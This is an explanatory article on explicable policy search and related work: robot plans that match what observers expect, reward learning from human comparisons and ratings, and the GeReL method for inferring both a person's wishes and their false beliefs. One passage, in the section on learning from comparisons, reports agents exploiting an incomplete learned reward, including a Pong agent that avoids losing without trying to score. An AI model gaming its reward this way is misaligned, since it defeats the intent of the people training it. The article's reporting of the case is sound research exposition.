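# Explicable policy search: learning behaviour that people expect from their comparisons

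## Expected behaviour and learning from comparisons

Explicable policy search trains a robot or software agent to do its task while behaving roughly as the people watching it expect. It is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and gradually shifts towards actions that bring more reward. Ze Gong and Yu Zhang of Arizona State University introduced the method in 2021 and published a fuller version in 2022. It combines older research on robot plans that make sense to an onlooker with older research on learning a reward by asking people to compare short clips of behaviour.

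Gong and Zhang (2022), in *Explicable Policy Search*, introduce the problem with a drone that has to fly to a destination. On a calm day it flies almost straight there, and anyone watching would expect as much. Now suppose that a heavy wind is blowing and that the observer does not know it. Straight flight may be impossible. The drone can still reach its goal along a curve or along a zigzag. The curve is more efficient, because it needs fewer sharp turns. The zigzag probably looks more expected, because it stays closer to the straight flight that the observer has in mind. (This is a thought experiment; Gong and Zhang did not put the two paths in front of real observers.)

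The zigzag is more explicable. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Explicability?*, define explicability as the closeness of a plan to what the observer expects, given a goal that the observer knows. Legibility, by contrast, is how well a movement reveals which of several possible goals the agent is pursuing. A drone with two landing pads ahead might swing wide early on to show which one it is heading for, which would be legible but odd. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, gave the two properties separate mathematical definitions, under the names "legible" and "predictable", and their experiments confirmed that the two can conflict.

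*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) distinguishes an agent that conforms to people's expectations from one that changes those expectations by communicating. For example, if someone told the observer about the wind, the curve would no longer be surprising. Gong and Zhang have in mind settings where talking takes too much effort, such as people and machines working side by side, or where a surprise could do harm before anyone has time to explain it.

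### Two models of one task

Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state s (for the drone, its position and speed) and takes an action a (a setting of the rotors). The dynamics, written T(s′|s, a), give the probability of each next state s′. A reward function r(s, a) attaches a number to each step, for instance a large positive number on arrival and a small negative one for every sharp turn. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. An agent that follows a policy produces a trajectory τ, the full sequence of states and actions, and the probability of that trajectory is a product:

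p(τ) = ρ(s₀) × π(a₀|s₀) × T(s₁|s₀, a₀) × π(a₁|s₁) × T(s₂|s₁, a₁) × …

Here ρ(s₀) is the probability of the starting state. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward, where later rewards usually count a little less than earlier ones.

This product includes the dynamics as well as the policy, so two people who agree completely about how a drone will steer can still disagree about where it will go. For example, a drone that always steers straight ahead might hold its line in the wind with probability 0.2 each second, while an observer who thinks the air is calm assumes a probability of 0.95. The true probability of three seconds of straight flight is then 0.2³, or 0.008, but the observer's estimate is 0.95³, or about 0.86.

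Gong and Zhang work with two models of the same task, which share the same states and actions. The agent's model consists of the true dynamics T_A and the reward r_A that its designer engineered. The observer's model consists of her beliefs T_H about the dynamics and the reward r_H that she would have the agent pursue. She uses T_H and r_H to work out how the agent ought to behave, which gives the expected policy π_H. Gong and Zhang assume that she does this in a "noisily rational" way, giving a higher probability to actions that look better to her but not calculating perfectly. *Safe Explicable Policy Search* (Hanni, Montaño and Zhang, 2025) keeps the same division into two models.

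An agent can therefore surprise its observer for two reasons. She may be wrong about the dynamics, as in the wind example, or she may want something that the designer did not. An observer who understands the wind but dislikes drones over her garden may expect a detour that r_A does not reward. The 2021 workshop version, *Explicable Policy Search via Preference-Based Learning under Human Biases*, already traced human biases to these two sources.

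According to Sreedharan and colleagues, the agent cannot discard its own model and simply do what the observer expects, because plans based on her model may be extremely inefficient or impossible for the agent to carry out. Her model can therefore guide the search for a plan but cannot determine the result. For example, the observer of the windblown drone expects a flight that the weather makes impossible.

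Gong and Zhang assume that T_H stays fixed while the observer watches, which is somewhat doubtful. They defend this for ingrained cognitive biases, but concede that a belief that comes from missing information can change and would then need monitoring. The drone's observer lacks information, and after seeing the drone pushed sideways a few times, she will presumably start to suspect a wind.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

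The observer could not write down the model in her head. Few people can state the probability that a drone drifts two metres to the left, but they can watch two clips and pick one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard procedure for training an agent from such choices. It was designed for tasks for which nobody knows how to write a reward, such as scrambling an egg.

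1. The agent acts under its current policy, and the program stores the trajectories.
2. The program cuts out two segments, each one or two seconds long, and shows them to a person. The person picks one, calls them equal or says that they cannot compare them, in which case the program drops the pair.
3. The program adjusts a neural network that assigns a reward to every step, so that the network's predictions fit all the choices collected so far.
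4. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to earn as much of this learned reward as it can, and the new policy supplies fresh segments to compare.

The third step needs a rule that connects rewards to choices. Christiano and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If R₁ and R₂ are the rewards of the two segments, each summed over its steps, then

P(first segment chosen) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

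With sums of 3 and 2, this gives 20.1 / (20.1 + 7.4), or 0.73, so the model predicts that people will pick the first segment about three times in four. The prediction depends only on the difference between the sums, so sums of 103 and 102 also give 0.73, and equal sums give 0.5. Elo ratings in chess similarly convert a gap in points into a chance of winning. Comparisons therefore cannot determine the zero point of the reward, and Christiano and colleagues rescale the learned rewards to a standard mean and spread before using them.

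The program fits the network by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. If the model gave the first segment a probability of 0.73 and the person picked it, the loss is 0.31. If the person picked the second, the loss is 1.31, and the program adjusts the rewards to give that choice a higher probability. The data don't record which moment in a segment decided the choice, so the network has to learn this from many overlapping comparisons.

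People also make mistakes. Under the formula alone, one careless click on an obvious pair would carry an enormous penalty, so Christiano and colleagues assume that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time. The 0.73 then becomes 0.71, and no prediction can exceed 0.95. They also train several reward networks at once and show people the pairs on which the networks disagree most, though in their own tests this made performance worse on some tasks.

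With 700 comparisons the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on a set of simulated robot tasks, although the agent never saw the true reward. Results were more mixed on Atari video games with 5,500 comparisons from people, and in Qbert the agent never got past the first level. Each result with real human feedback comes from a single training run, so the exact rankings mean little. A more durable finding is that the person has to keep judging as the behaviour changes. When the researchers gathered all the comparisons at the start of training, the network learned only part of the true reward, and the policy exploited what was missing. In Pong the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, and the rallies went on endlessly.

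Christiano and colleagues credit Akrour and colleagues with the same basic approach, applied to whole trajectories in much simpler tasks. They say their way of asking people closely follows Wilson and colleagues, whose experiments used simulated answers instead of human ones. The new part in 2017 was the scale, and later work on explicability adopted this version.

The weakest assumption is probably that people compare segments by their summed reward. A segment that starts next to the goal and reaches it despite poor decisions may collect more reward than a faultless segment that starts far away, and under the Bradley–Terry formula people would tend to choose the first. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, note that summed reward is still the most common assumption, but that earlier work found that regret, a measure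 of how far each decision in a segment falls short of the best one available, fits human choices better. Gong and Zhang keep the summed form and list it among their assumptions.

### Entropy and KL divergence

Explicable policy search also needs a measure of how far the agent's behaviour lies from the behaviour that the observer expects. Both are probability distributions over trajectories, and the usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions p and q over the same outcomes,

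KL(p‖q) = sum over outcomes of p × log(p / q)

Suppose the drone has only two options, the curve and the zigzag, and flies the curve 90 per cent of the time. If the observer thought the two equally likely, the divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or 0.37 with natural logarithms. If she gave the curve only a 1 per cent chance, it is 3.82. It is zero only when the two distributions match exactly. The measure is also asymmetric, so swapping p and q in the first case gives 0.51. Because the agent's distribution comes first, the penalty is heaviest when the agent often surprises the observer by doing things she thought nearly impossible. Gong and Zhang define their explicability score as the negative of this divergence, and their agent maximises its task reward plus a weighted share of the score.

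Entropy measures how spread out a single distribution is, and equals minus the sum of p × log p. An even split between curve and zigzag has an entropy of 0.69, the maximum for two outcomes. A 90–10 split has an entropy of 0.33, and a drone that always flies the curve has zero.

Entropy matters here because Gong and Zhang train their policies with soft actor-critic (SAC), which Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) describe in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*. SAC trains one network, the actor, to choose actions and another, the critic, to estimate the reward that will follow. It reuses stored experience, whereas many other algorithms need fresh data for nearly every update. It maximises expected reward plus a bonus for the policy's entropy, so the agent learns to succeed while acting as randomly as the task permits.

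### Preferred and expected

Christiano and colleagues asked people which of two segments was better. Gong and Zhang use the same method but ask which segment is more expected. The network then learns a surrogate reward, u_H, that scores how expected a piece of behaviour is.

The same person can give opposite answers to the two questions. After watching a clip of the curve and a clip of the zigzag, the drone's observer may well prefer the curve, because it is smooth and she dislikes jerky flying, but say she expected the zigzag, because it stays close to the straight line. A network trained on her first answer would reward smoothness, while one trained on her second would reward closeness to a path that the drone cannot fly. Telling her about the wind may reverse her second answer, because it changes her belief T_H but not her taste for smooth flying.

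In principle, a preference reflects only r_H, while an expectation reflects both r_H and T_H. But false beliefs can also affect preferences, and Gong and Zhang warn that they can skew feedback so badly that the learner infers the opposite of what the person wants.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used a simple delivery game to test whether the wording of the question changes people's answers. They asked some participants "Which path do you prefer?", others which path had better immediate outcomes, and others which path reflected better decision-making. Asking about immediate outcomes moved answers towards the summed-reward model by a small but statistically significant amount. Asking about decision-making produced no significant shift towards the regret model. The evidence is weak, with only nine people per wording, and none of the wordings mentioned expectation, so the size of the gap between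 "preferred" and "expected" is still unknown.

Researchers do not always distinguish what people expect from what they prefer. *What are Social Norms for Low-speed Autonomous Vehicle Navigation in Crowded Environments?* (2025), an online survey about a slow self-driving cart among pedestrians, set out to study people's preferences but describes its results as an assessment of their expectations. Participants tended to favour the cart overtaking on the left, citing the rule that faster vehicles keep left on the road. The paper suggests that they may have carried over an expectation from road traffic. If so, a cart trained on their answers would learn a traffic habit, even if pedestrians do not care which side it passes on.

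## Robot plans scored by people, 2016 to 2019

The first systems to learn explicability from human feedback used classical planning, in which a program works out a complete plan before the robot moves. A state is a list of facts, such as "the cup is on the tray". Each action has a cost, preconditions (facts that must hold before the robot can take it) and effects (facts that it makes true or false). A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal, and its cost is the sum of its actions' costs. Actions are deterministic, meaning that they always have exactly the effects that the model lists.

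Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues, in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (2017), brought the observer into this kind of planning. One of their examples is a robot that has to darken a bright room. People would expect it to close the blinds or switch off the lights, but the plan that uses the least battery power may be to drive to the window and block the sun with its body. (In the 2015 preprint the cheap plan was to break the light bulbs.) The planner should therefore

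minimise cost(robot's plan) + α × distance(robot's plan, expected plan)

The designer chooses the weight α. When α is zero, this is ordinary planning, and a larger α makes the robot accept more cost to look normal. Gong and Zhang later used the same weighted sum, but with reward in place of cost.

### Labelling the actions of a plan

Zhang and colleagues could not compute this distance directly, because the expected plan exists only in the observer's head. Instead, they learned to predict people's reactions to the robot's plan. Drawing on psychological research, they assumed that people make sense of a plan by assigning its actions to larger tasks, and that an action is inexplicable if it fits none of these tasks.

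They illustrate this with a rover on a small grid, which has to fill a storage area and observe two locations. The available task labels are "collect", "store" and "observe". The rover drives to a resource and loads it, and the observer labels both actions "collect". She now expects it to drive to the storage area, but it goes to a different square. This surprises her, but she can explain it because the square is next to a location that the rover must observe. The rover then drives straight back. She can't think of a task this serves, so she leaves the label empty.

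The plan's score is the share of its actions that have at least one label. A ten-action plan with two puzzling actions scores 0.8. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest replacing the distance with a penalty equal to the share of actions without a label, here 0.2. In theory, a robot could improve its score by padding the plan with extra actions. Zhang and colleagues think this is unlikely to work because people judge an action in its context and would leave the padding unlabelled, but they did not test this on people.

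To predict labels for new plans, they trained a conditional random field, a statistical model that labels a whole sequence at once, so one action's label can depend on its neighbour's. Its inputs are a description of each action and the facts that hold after it. The planner uses this model as it searches. For every possible next action, it estimates the rest of the plan in a simplified world where actions never make a fact false. It then predicts labels for the whole sequence and combines the resulting score with the estimated cost. The search is greedy, so it may miss the plan with the best combined score.

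Zhang and colleagues first tested this on simulated rovers, with a program supplying the labels in place of people. The rovers had errands hidden from the imagined observer, so they seemed to wander. Predicted scores generally fell between 50 and 150 per cent of the true ones. Zhang and colleagues call this effective, but the range is wide for a score that cannot exceed 1. The predictions were still good enough to rank plans. Choosing the plan with the highest predicted score from 20 candidates clearly beat choosing one at random, except when there was at most one hidden errand.

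They report the added plan length only for a related measure, the share of actions after which the labeller correctly guesses the next task. They call it predictability, though it is closer to what Dragan and colleagues call legibility. Plans optimised for this measure were on average about 6.5 per cent longer than ordinary ones, and 12 per cent longer in the worst of six trials.

### Heavy blocks that look light

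*Plan Explicability for Robot Task Planning*, a 2016 workshop paper by Zhang and colleagues, used a physical robot that builds towers from blocks to test plans with people. Some of the blocks are heavy and take the robot more effort to lift. The robot can identify them from markers, but to a person all the blocks look alike. In one scenario, a heavy block stands on the left of the table. The plan that takes the least effort leaves it there and stacks two light blocks on top, which requires more moves. The extra moves look pointless to an observer who can't tell the blocks apart, so the explicable plan lifts the heavy block.

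An invented example illustrates how to choose between the two plans using the weighted sum. Suppose that leaving the heavy block has a plan cost of 10 and lifting it has a plan cost of 12. The labelling model predicts an empty label for 40 per cent of the actions in the first plan and 5 per cent in the second.

| Plan | Cost | Unlabelled share | Total, α = 2 | Total, α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
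| Leave the heavy block | 10 | 0.40 | 10.8 | 14.0 |
| Lift the heavy block | 12 | 0.05 | 12.1 | 12.5 |

With α at 10, the plan with the higher cost wins because its predicted score is much higher. The two plans tie when α is about 5.7, where α times the score gap of 0.35 equals the extra cost of 2. People's labels supply the scores of 0.40 and 0.05 but do not help set α, which depends on a judgement about how much extra work is worth doing to avoid puzzling someone.

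The training set had only 23 plans for towers of three blocks, which the researchers expanded to about 15,000 examples by swapping the names of the blocks. Thirteen people recruited on campus watched videos of the robot solving eight new problems, with towers of three to five blocks, once with the most efficient plan and once with the explicable one. They labelled every action and rated how comprehensible each plan was on a scale of 1 to 10. They could make sense of 77.8 per cent of the actions in the most efficient plans and 97.3 per cent in the explicable ones. The average ratings were 6.92 and 9.65.

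The difference is large and statistically significant, and it held for towers taller than any in training. But the researchers chose test problems in which the plans were likely to look odd, so the gap is weak evidence of how often a robot would puzzle people in ordinary work. The study also had only one task label, "building tower", so people were in effect answering yes or no for each action. The study did not use human judges to test the richer idea of sorting actions into several tasks.

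*Interactive Plan Explicability in Human-Robot Teaming* (Zakershahrak and Zhang, 2019) used the same yes-or-no question in a simulated disaster search. A person tells a remote robot which location to visit next, and the robot can detect blocked paths that the person does not know about. After every robot action, the person said whether it made sense. With 34 labelled runs for training, the method produced plans that scored 0.820 on four test problems, against 0.672 for an ordinary planner. All the gain came from two of the four problems, and the paper leaves open whether the method makes the team work better.

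### Distance from an expected plan

Kulkarni, Chakraborti and colleagues (2016), in *Explicable Robot Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, assume instead that the robot has a written model of what the observer believes about it. They consider this realistic for households and factories, where there is often a clear norm for how a job should be done. The observer's model uses the same facts as the robot's own, but its actions may have different preconditions, effects and costs. Kulkarni and colleagues assume that the observer expects the lowest-cost plans in this model, so an ordinary planner can compute them.

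They compare the robot's plan with an expected one using three distances that planning researchers had developed to generate varied sets of plans. Each distance ranges from 0 to 1.

- The action distance is 1 minus the number of actions that the plans share, divided by the number of distinct actions in either plan. It ignores the order of the actions.
- The causal link distance is the same calculation for causal links. A causal link joins two successive actions, where the first makes a fact true that the second needs.
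- The state sequence distance compares the plans' states step by step, using the same kind of overlap between their facts, and averages the results over the length of the longer plan. Each step that the shorter plan lacks counts as a complete mismatch.

In their example, a robot crosses a grid in which some squares have glass floors. The observer expects it to go straight across in four moves, but she does not know that glass forces the robot to use resource-intensive sensors, which makes a six-move detour optimal. The two plans share three of seven distinct moves, so their action distance is 4/7, or 0.57. They share one of seven causal links, so their causal link distance is 0.86. Their state sequence distance is 0.80.

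If the observer's model allows several expected plans, the program uses the one closest to the robot's plan. Sreedharan and colleagues call this a stand-in, since nobody knows which plan a person has in mind. *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI* (2021) notes that researchers have not agreed on how to measure the distance between plans or on which plans to count as expected.

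Kulkarni and colleagues use human scores to determine how much each distance matters. People mark every action in a plan as explicable (1) or not (0), and the plan's score is the average. A regression model then learns to predict the score from the three distances.

Using the prediction in a search is hard because each added action can raise or lower a plan's score. If a car moves into the left lane in three steps and then switches on its left indicator, that last action lowers the score of the whole plan. The first complete plan the search finds may therefore not be the best one. Kulkarni and colleagues use an anytime search, which finds a usable plan early and improves it for as long as it runs. They call it reconciliation search. It explores the partial plans with the best predicted scores first and discards any that exceed a cost limit. After finding a solution, it continues until it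 has covered every loop-free plan within the limit or runs out of time.

The 2019 short version by Kulkarni, Zha and colleagues, *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, still defines the best plan as the one that minimises cost plus a penalty for inexplicability. But the search looks for the plan with the highest predicted score within the cost limit, even if the runner-up has a much lower cost, so its trade-off differs from that of the weighted sum.

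### The car and the delivery robot

For the simulated car, 20 licensed drivers scored 40 plans covering 16 driving problems. Four people saw each plan, and the researchers collected 159 scores. The drivers also answered eight questions about how such a car should behave, and the researchers built the observer's model from the majority answers. All 20 said that the car should signal before changing lanes. The researchers left out rules on which opinion was almost evenly split, such as whether the car should signal whenever it drifts from the centre of its lane. The model therefore describes only the expectations that most of the drivers shared.

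The best regression method, a random forest (an average over many decision trees), reached an R² of 0.90, meaning it accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in the scores. A simple linear method reached 0.54, so the link between distance and explicability is probably far from linear. Kulkarni and colleagues do not say whether they measured the fit on plans that were not used to train the model. If they did not, 0.90 overstates the model's accuracy, since a random forest can fit 159 examples closely without predicting new ones well.

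The better evidence comes from 13 new driving problems, on which ten people scored both an ordinary planner's optimal plan and the explicable plan. The explicable plan scored higher on all 13. In seven of the problems the higher score required a suboptimal plan, but in the other six the explicable plan was also optimal. For example, signalling before a lane change takes as many actions as signalling after it, so an ordinary planner has no reason to prefer either order. The action distance cannot separate the two orders either, since both plans contain the same actions, but the state sequence distance can.

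The second study used a Fetch robot, a wheeled machine with one arm, which carries drinks, parcels and electronic devices on a tray. Its optimal plan is to carry a drink and a device together, which risks a spill. An expert wrote the observer's model without using a questionnaire. This model penalises that risk heavily, so the expected plan is to make separate trips. Training used only 40 scores, with two people scoring each plan, and the best fit fell to an R² of 0.75.

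Nine people then scored plans for eight new delivery problems from pictures of the intermediate steps. They again scored the explicable plans higher, and gave the lowest scores to some of the low-cost plans in which the robot stacked cups on top of devices. Every explicable plan had a higher cost than the lowest-cost plan. The people scoring the plans were not necessarily mistaken about the robot. Someone who dislikes seeing coffee next to a laptop may understand the robot well but care more about the laptop than the robot's designer did.

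### Changing expectations, noise and continuous control

The labelling and distance methods both treat the observer's expectations as fixed throughout the plan, as Gong and Zhang later did. In *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming*, Hanni and Zhang (2021) consider this reasonable only when the observer sees the whole plan at once. In their example, a robot fetches valuables from a burning building, and the observer starts to expect detours after seeing it avoid a corridor near the fire. Their planner predicts such changes in expectations, but it needs a list of every model the observer might hold.

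Noise is a more basic obstacle. In a gusty wind, the same steering commands take a drone along a different path each time, so there is no single pair of plans to compare. The observer may be surprised by how often the drone swerves, which none of the three distances measures. Explicable policy search therefore compares distributions of trajectories.

Continuous actions are also a problem. The action distance treats two actions as either identical or unrelated, so turns of 10.1 and 10.2 degrees count as unrelated. Labelling is difficult too, because people would have to label thousands of actions for a drone that adjusts its rotors many times a second, and few of those actions mean anything on their own.

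The distance method also requires someone to write down the observer's model. An eight-question survey was enough for a toy car with a handful of manoeuvres, but it would not be enough for the windblown drone. The labelling method doesn't need a written model, but an empty label records only that an action was puzzling, not what the person expected instead.

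## The coffee robot: ratings from people who misjudge the robot

A person may give a robot a low score because she wants it to behave differently or because she is wrong about what it can do. The planning studies did not need to distinguish between these reasons, since they only had to predict the score, but a robot that is trying to learn what people want does. Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, showed that a learner that ignores people's false beliefs about the robot can infer the opposite of what they want.

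The first example is a robot vacuum cleaner that can handle most floors but may get stuck on hardwood, which is too slippery for it. It cleans every room except the living room, which has a hardwood floor. An owner who knew about the problem would rate this highly, but one who doesn't will probably give it a low rating. Owners can also rate the robot too highly. Suppose it gets stuck in the living room but still cleans it, very slowly. An owner who thinks the robot is designed to clean one room at a time may be quite satisfied.

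*What Do You Want Me To Do?*, a doctoral dissertation by Gong (2022), describes how such a mistake can affect a robot's behaviour in other situations. A campus delivery robot is fully waterproof, but a user thinks rain could damage it and prefers it to take covered paths in wet weather. The robot may learn that covered paths are valuable in themselves and take them in sunshine too.

### Inferring wishes and beliefs together

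Gong and Zhang's method is GeReL, short for "generalized reward learning with biased beliefs about domain dynamics". It takes a set of robot trajectories and one person's rating of each, and infers both her reward r_H and her belief T_H about the dynamics.

Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016) had already inferred both in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, but they used demonstrations, in which a person performs the task herself and her choices reflect what she thinks each action will do. Zhang points out in *EAGER*, a set of project slides, that the trajectories in GeReL contain no information about the person's false belief, because the robot generates them at random. That information comes only from her ratings.

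The reward of a state is a weighted sum of features the designer chose in advance. One feature might be whether the robot is wet, and its weight would measure how much the person minds. GeReL models the weights with a Gaussian distribution. The belief T_H contains a separate probability distribution over next states for each pair of state and action. GeReL models each of these with a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over probability distributions. It can represent, for example, that the person probably puts the chance of a spill near 10 per cent but might put it much higher.

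The weights and the belief together determine the expected policy π_H, which GeReL uses to predict ratings:

rating = top rating × (π_H(a₁|s₁) × π_H(a₂|s₂) × … × π_H(aₙ|sₙ))^(1/n)

The predicted rating is the top rating multiplied by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the expected policy gives to the robot's actions. If a trajectory has three actions with probabilities of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1, their product is 0.064 and its cube root is 0.4, so the predicted rating on a scale up to 10 is 4. An ordinary average would give 5.7, because a single very surprising action lowers it less. Taking the nth root keeps long trajectories from getting low ratings just because they are long. Actual ratings differ from the prediction by Gaussian noise of a fixed size.

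So GeReL treats a rating as a measure of how expected the behaviour was, much like an explicability score. This is convenient but not very realistic. If two actions look equally good to the observer, neither can have a probability above 0.5, and a flawless trajectory through such states gets at most 5 out of 10. And if the robot does everything as expected but spills the coffee on the last step through bad luck, the formula predicts the same rating as if it hadn't spilled any.

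Bayes' rule determines how probable each combination of weights and beliefs is given the ratings, but here this distribution is too complicated to compute exactly. Gong and Zhang therefore use variational inference, which approximates it by adjusting a simpler distribution q until the two are as close as possible.

1. The program draws samples of the weights and beliefs from q.
2. For each sample it works out the expected policy and predicts a rating for every trajectory.
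3. It checks how well the predictions fit the real ratings and how plausible the sample was to begin with.
4. It shifts q towards the samples that did well, and repeats.

In formal terms, the program maximises the average, over samples from q, of

log p(ratings, trajectories, weights, T_H) − log q(weights, T_H)

Raising this quantity lowers the KL divergence from q to the exact answer. To keep the calculation manageable, q treats the weights and the beliefs as independent. This means that if the ratings fit a person who fears spills and strongly dislikes a wet robot, and equally fit a person who does neither, q cannot represent "both or neither". Gong and Zhang acknowledge that the solution is not unique, and researchers dispute whether such inference is possible without further assumptions.

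### Reversed controls on a grid

The first test used a simulated grid of 7 by 7 squares, with a reward in one corner (weight 5) and a penalty in another (weight −5). The robot had four actions: up, down, left and right. A program simulated an observer who held one of two false beliefs about these actions. In the first, she thought up and down were reversed. In the second, she thought "up" moved the robot left, "down" moved it right, "left" moved it up and "right" moved it down.

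Suppose the reward is in a top corner and the observer thinks the robot's "up" and "down" actions are swapped. She wants the robot to go up, so she gives the "up" action low ratings. A learner that assumes she understands the controls infers that she wants the robot to stay away from the top.

Gong and Zhang compared GeReL with three alternatives. The first is SERD, a method by Herman and colleagues that Gong and Zhang adapted to ratings. The second, "GeReL without belief learning", is GeReL with the belief fixed at the true dynamics. The third, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning (MaxEnt-IRL), also assumes a correct belief but learns from demonstrations, which Gong and Zhang generated from the simulated observer's own policy. The reward and belief errors below are L2 distances from the true values (the square root of the summed squared differences). The policy error is the KL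 divergence between the inferred and the actual expected policy. All three errors are averages over several runs.

| False belief and error | GeReL | SERD | GeReL without belief learning | MaxEnt-IRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up and down reversed: reward error | 12.17 | 16.43 | 26.72 | 23.32 |
| Up and down reversed: belief error | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Up and down reversed: policy error | 0.11 | 0.47 | 1.46 | 1.68 |
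| All directions rotated: reward error | 12.61 | 17.62 | 23.96 | 28.02 |
| All directions rotated: belief error | 0.08 | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| All directions rotated: policy error | 0.23 | 0.63 | 1.43 | 1.55 |

The two methods that assume a correct belief did badly throughout, and when up and down were reversed, they converged in the opposite direction from the true reward. SERD found the right pattern of rewards but was less accurate about their size. Gong and Zhang attribute this inaccuracy to the way SERD calculates the value of a state, which blurs the difference between the best action and the others.

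GeReL recovered the belief much better than the reward. With up and down reversed, learning the belief cut the belief error by 89 per cent but the reward error by only 54 per cent. If the reward distance of 12.17 covers all 49 squares, the typical error is about 1.7 per square, which is not small next to weights of 5 and −5. GeReL gets the pattern of the reward right, but it would be too strong to say that it recovers the true reward.

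The test was also rather favourable to GeReL. The simulated ratings came from a known reward and belief with Gaussian noise, as GeReL assumes, so the experiment tests the inference but not the rating formula. The simulated observer is odd, because she keeps her mistaken belief about the controls even though every trajectory shows the "up" action moving the robot up. A person watching a real robot would see its movement but not the command behind it, so that mistake might not affect their ratings.

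### Umbrellas and spilled coffee

For a test with people, Gong and Zhang used the coffee robot, a standard small planning problem in which a robot has to buy a cup of coffee and bring it to a person in an office. *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (2019) describes the usual version, with six yes-or-no facts (such as whether it is raining and whether the robot has an umbrella) and four actions. The umbrella keeps the robot dry, but in Gong and Zhang's version it can also make the robot spill the coffee.

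One group of participants saw a humanoid robot and the other a wheeled "mobile" robot. Both groups saw the same seven trajectories (eight, according to Gong), which varied in whether it was sunny or rainy, whether the robot used an umbrella, and whether it spilled the coffee. Gong and Zhang kept the number low so that people would not learn much about the robot. They also stipulated that the humanoid was actually less likely to spill while using the umbrella.

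They recruited 20 people per group on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They excluded anyone who finished in under three minutes or failed a check (a trajectory of random actions that deserved the lowest rating), which left 12 valid responses in each group. Before seeing the robot act, participants answered two questions on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Question | Mobile robot | Humanoid | p-value |
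|---|---|---|---|
| How much more likely is a spill when the robot uses an umbrella? | 2.92 | 3.58 | 0.047 |
| How much do you care about the robot being wet? | 2.83 | 3.67 | 0.027 |

People therefore thought the humanoid was more likely to spill, although the researchers had made the mobile robot more likely to. They also minded more about the humanoid getting wet. The humanoid group then gave low ratings when the robot went through rain without an umbrella or carried one in sunshine. The mobile group gave fewer low ratings.

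Gong and Zhang then ran GeReL on each person's ratings. It generally inferred that people thought a spill was more likely with the humanoid than with the mobile robot, and that they cared more about the humanoid getting wet. Both results matched people's answers to the questions. Without belief learning, the same program inferred that people cared more about the mobile robot getting wet.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a spill takes away 10 points. Using the umbrella is then worthwhile if the person's dislike of a wet robot exceeds 10 times the chance of a spill. People put this chance at 40 per cent for the humanoid and 10 per cent for the mobile robot, but the true chances are 10 per cent for the humanoid and 40 per cent for the mobile robot. Someone who wants the humanoid to use the umbrella must therefore dislike a wet robot by more than 4 points, while for the mobile robot more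 than 1 point is enough. A learner that uses the true chances would infer a dislike of more than 1 point for the humanoid and more than 4 for the mobile robot, so it may well conclude that people care more about keeping the mobile robot dry.

The reversal in the user study is thus between two groups, and no individual participant turned out to like wet robots. The error is still serious, but less so than confusing the reward with the penalty, as happened on the grid.

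The evidence has other weaknesses too. Each group had only twelve people, and neither result is significant after the usual correction for running two tests, which lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.025. GeReL had to estimate each person's wishes and beliefs from about seven ratings, so its estimates probably depended heavily on its starting assumptions. The robot's appearance changed people's wishes as well as their beliefs, so the study can't isolate the effect of the beliefs. The participants were wrong only about a spill rate that the researchers had made up.

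Gong and Zhang also assume the true dynamics are known. GeReL hardly needs them, since its predicted ratings depend only on the person's beliefs. But a robot that doesn't know its spill rate cannot tell whether the person's belief about it is false.

### Later evidence that beliefs shape feedback

Six years later, the same laboratory still described the effect of false beliefs on feedback in such tasks as "largely hypothesized". Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) tested this effect in a randomised trial with 211 people, reported in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*. Participants helped plan a route for an elf across a grid with deadly holes. Some read that the ground was stable and others that it was slippery, but the goal was the same. They never saw the elf move, so they could not correct their beliefs by watching.

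The instructions changed how people compared routes, corrected them and blocked them. The part of the effect explained by people's beliefs about slipping was about 0.6 standard deviations when the pictures showed grass and 0.3 when they showed ice. This is much better evidence that beliefs shape feedback than the coffee study provides, though the instructions were blunt and most participants were undergraduates. Shaheen and colleagues did not train a learner on the answers, so the claim that inferred preferences can reverse still rests on the earlier work.

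*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025), an independent study, found a smaller effect. The researchers showed people a video of a self-driving car either driving well or crashing, then asked them to compare pairs of clips, one faster and one more cautious. With 46 people in each group, those who had seen the crash leaned more towards the cautious clips than those who had seen the car drive well (p = 0.015), but neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no video. The study also concerned a different belief, about how skilfully the car would drive rather than what its actions would do.

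### Ratings or comparisons

Ratings are quick to collect. In a study of 20 users, *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports about 14 ratings a minute, against 8.7 comparisons. Ratings can also carry more information than comparisons. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) notes that a comparison between two poor behaviours cannot show that both are poor.

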